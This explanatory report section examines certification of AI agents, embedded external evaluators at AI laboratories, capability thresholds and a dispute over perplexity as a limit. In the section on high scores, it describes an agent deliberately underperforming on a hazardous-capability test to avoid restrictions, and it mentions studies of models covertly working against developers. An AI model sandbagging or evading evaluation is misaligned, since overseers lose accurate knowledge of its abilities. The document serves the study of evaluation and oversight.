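*Delegation Rights*, which favours certifying agents for specific tasks, is mainly about a platform's power to refuse them. A shopping site may want to block a customer's agent because it is unsafe, or because it skips the advertisements. Letting the site refuse any agent gives developers less reason to invest in good ones, while making it accept every agent leaves the site and its other users to bear some of the harm that agents cause. Under the paper's proposal, a platform could refuse uncertified agents but couldn't refuse a certified one merely for being automated. Certification would require clear authorisation that the user can revoke, records for audit, limits on traffic and data collection, and measures to reduce risk. Most of these requirements don't measure how well an agent does its task.

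*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) points to a more basic gap, the lack of any formal protocol for issuing, renewing, suspending or revoking agents' certificates. Being unable to suspend them could do the most damage. Before a national data bank opened in 1990, an American doctor who had lost a licence in one state could often start again in another. A developer could rename a suspended agent much more easily than a doctor could move. Ruan proposes dividing authority so that no single agent sets its own task, carries it out and judges the result. The NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, is developing a blockchain network for this purpose. The paper illustrates it with a design for cross-border payments, not results from a working system.

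### What existing schemes test

Existing certificates mostly concern the firm that runs an agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors check its policies, risk assessments and records. A firm could hold this certificate while its agent got a tenth of refunds wrong, as long as the firm had a process for finding and correcting mistakes.

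AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to examining the agent. It combines an audit of the firm's controls with repeated technical tests of security, safety and reliability. Because the company also arranges insurance for agents, a certificate can affect whether a business gets cover. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures has good reason to test strictly, although it also earns money by selling policies. The tests cover failures common to many agents, such as leaking customer data, so the shop would still have to check whether the agent applies its refund policy correctly.

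Government guidance is mostly voluntary. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises firms to limit what an agent can reach, decide when a person must approve its actions, test it before deployment and introduce it gradually. This is close to the staged grant described earlier, but the framework sets no pass mark. In February 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began work on standards for agents, emphasizing security and identity.

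The EU's AI Act is binding and treats systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. These systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, but for most high-risk systems the provider assesses its own compliance. The agent that decides rent claims could therefore go into use without any outside body having examined it.

The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration approves or clears it. The bill itself requires no examination or probation, and Congress has not passed it. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy, regardless of how well it performs. Utah's prescription pilots are a rare case in which an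 agent's permissions depend directly on its results.

### Examiners inside the laboratories

The most ambitious outside examinations take place at the AI laboratories and test whether models are dangerous, not whether they are good at a job. Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and evaluators can't find those by testing the finished model.

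Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

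Anthropic soon used this right heavily. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators gave their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had removed nothing from the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, probably because those reviewers had seen far less confidential material. Deeper access has thus produced conclusions that are probably better founded but harder for others to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

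Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely more on METR's independence. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks such connections would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

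METR's record is a partial answer. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to revise the report. An examiner afraid of its host would probably have been gentler. But good conduct so far doesn't answer the objection about access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners away.

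In November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
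| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring outputs | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from December; no publication on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

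Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so some people with authority over the company will see all the findings.

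OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

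Conversations with employees also have limited use as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits on Apollo's work as essential. Mowshowitz considers the four groups credible and the work valuable, but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

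At both companies, an assessor can publish an unfavourable finding, but the company still decides whether to train or release the model.

### High scores that open and high scores that close

A competence requirement gives permissions to agents with high scores. If the refund agent does well, it is allowed to pay customers without approval. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator adds safeguards or holds a system back, so a high score leads to restrictions. Both are forms of capability-gated deployment, in which a system's release or permissions depend on what tests show it can do, but they give developers opposite incentives.

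Suppose a firm requires an agent to score at least 60 on a test of hacking skill before it can find and repair security holes in the firm's servers. A regulator uses the same test and demands costly safeguards for agents that score above 80, because they could also help attackers. The developer then has a reason to submit an agent that scores 75. The agent might even underperform without the developer's involvement, if it detects the test and has learned to avoid restrictions. Conscripts and people who claim disability benefits have the same incentive to underperform when they are examined.

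The examiner therefore has to treat weak results differently in the two cases. If the refund agent fails because its supplier set it up badly, the supplier loses a sale and will fix the setup. When a low score lets a developer avoid restrictions, the developer gains from a bad setup, so the examiner should supply good tools, allow many attempts and try to draw out the model's best performance. A few failed attempts at a dangerous task are weak evidence that the model can't do it, just as a few clean trials are weak evidence that the refund agent is reliable, and the failures count only if the model was trying.

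Testing the model alone can also understate the danger. Feng and colleagues criticise laboratories' frameworks for testing whether a model can complete a risky task by itself. If one agent earns money without help and another needs a single click of approval, the risks are similar, but only the first crosses the frameworks' threshold.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's framework has similar "critical capability levels". Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. Requiring protections unless the developer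 can rule this out puts the burden of proof on the developer and removes much of the advantage of a weak test. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Some thresholds don't correspond to any test score. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Deciding whether they crossed it requires estimating how much faster a laboratory works because of its models, and informed people can disagree about that estimate. Who the examiner is therefore matters more than it does when the examiner only counts correct answers.

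### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler yardstick for comparing laboratories. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

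loss *L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*) ÷ *N*

perplexity = *e^L*

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better prediction.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of roughly 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Under the proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, laboratories wouldn't pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called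 for agreed limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up.

The proposal has two advantages. Loss falls smoothly as models improve, whereas scores on many benchmarks reach their maximum and stop being informative. A laboratory can also measure loss during pretraining, before the model is finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors. But perplexity indicates general ability, much as Greek verse did for Macaulay, and laboratories would be using it to predict dangers that it doesn't test.

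Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. One is that each laboratory measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Using private code keeps the test out of the training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

Kaplan also objects that perplexity misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If laboratories capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that the measure is easy to game. A laboratory close to the limit would want its loss to look high, and could raise it by choosing unusual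 code for the test, without changing the model.

An outside examiner could solve part of the problem by running every laboratory's model on the same hidden collection of text. The examiner would have to report loss per character, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. A loss of 0.9 per token is 0.225 per character if tokens average four characters, but 0.3 if they average three. Kaplan's post supports outside evaluators, while The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for them. Measuring loss on a shared text still wouldn't detect what reinforcement learning adds, so any limit would also need tests of finished models. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 is strong evidence for this, since a limit based on loss would have treated the two models as equivalent.

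### The case against certification

Certification costs small suppliers more per customer than large ones. Running and marking the refund examination described earlier costs about $5,250. A supplier with 10,000 customers can recover this by charging each of them 53 cents, while a supplier with 20 customers would have to charge each about $262. Certifiers can narrow the gap by testing common duties once and leaving each shop to test its own policy, or by charging small suppliers less.

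Established suppliers may also help write the standards and make them hard for newcomers to meet. Evidence from licensing people supports this worry. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of 12 studies but raised prices in nine of 11. Licensing has done better where incompetence can kill people. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated in 2020 that early American laws requiring midwives to have a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. This suggests requiring certificates for agents that renew prescriptions or decide benefit claims, while letting shops try uncertified agents on $10 refunds.

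A certificate can also give false assurance. Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged sites for certification. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from it and the checks were light. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau didn't have this problem. Certifiers of agents can also reduce the risk of false assurance by publishing the result and its scope, such as "wrong on 6 of 600 refunds up to $50, tested in May", which is harder to misread than a badge.

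Strict requirements may push work towards agents that nobody has examined. In 1981 Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found that American states with fewer electricians per person had more accidental electrocutions, and they linked the lower numbers of electricians to stricter licensing. People may have been doing their own wiring, although the states differed in other ways too. Similarly, an employee who finds the certified refund agent slow might paste complaints into an ordinary chatbot and follow its advice.

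A firm can't easily stop employees from asking an agent for advice, but it can control who makes payments. If the payment system accepts instructions only from certified agents and named employees, an uncertified agent can't send money by itself. This control fails when an agent uses an employee's login, which some firms allow. A firm should therefore give each agent its own login before requiring certificates.
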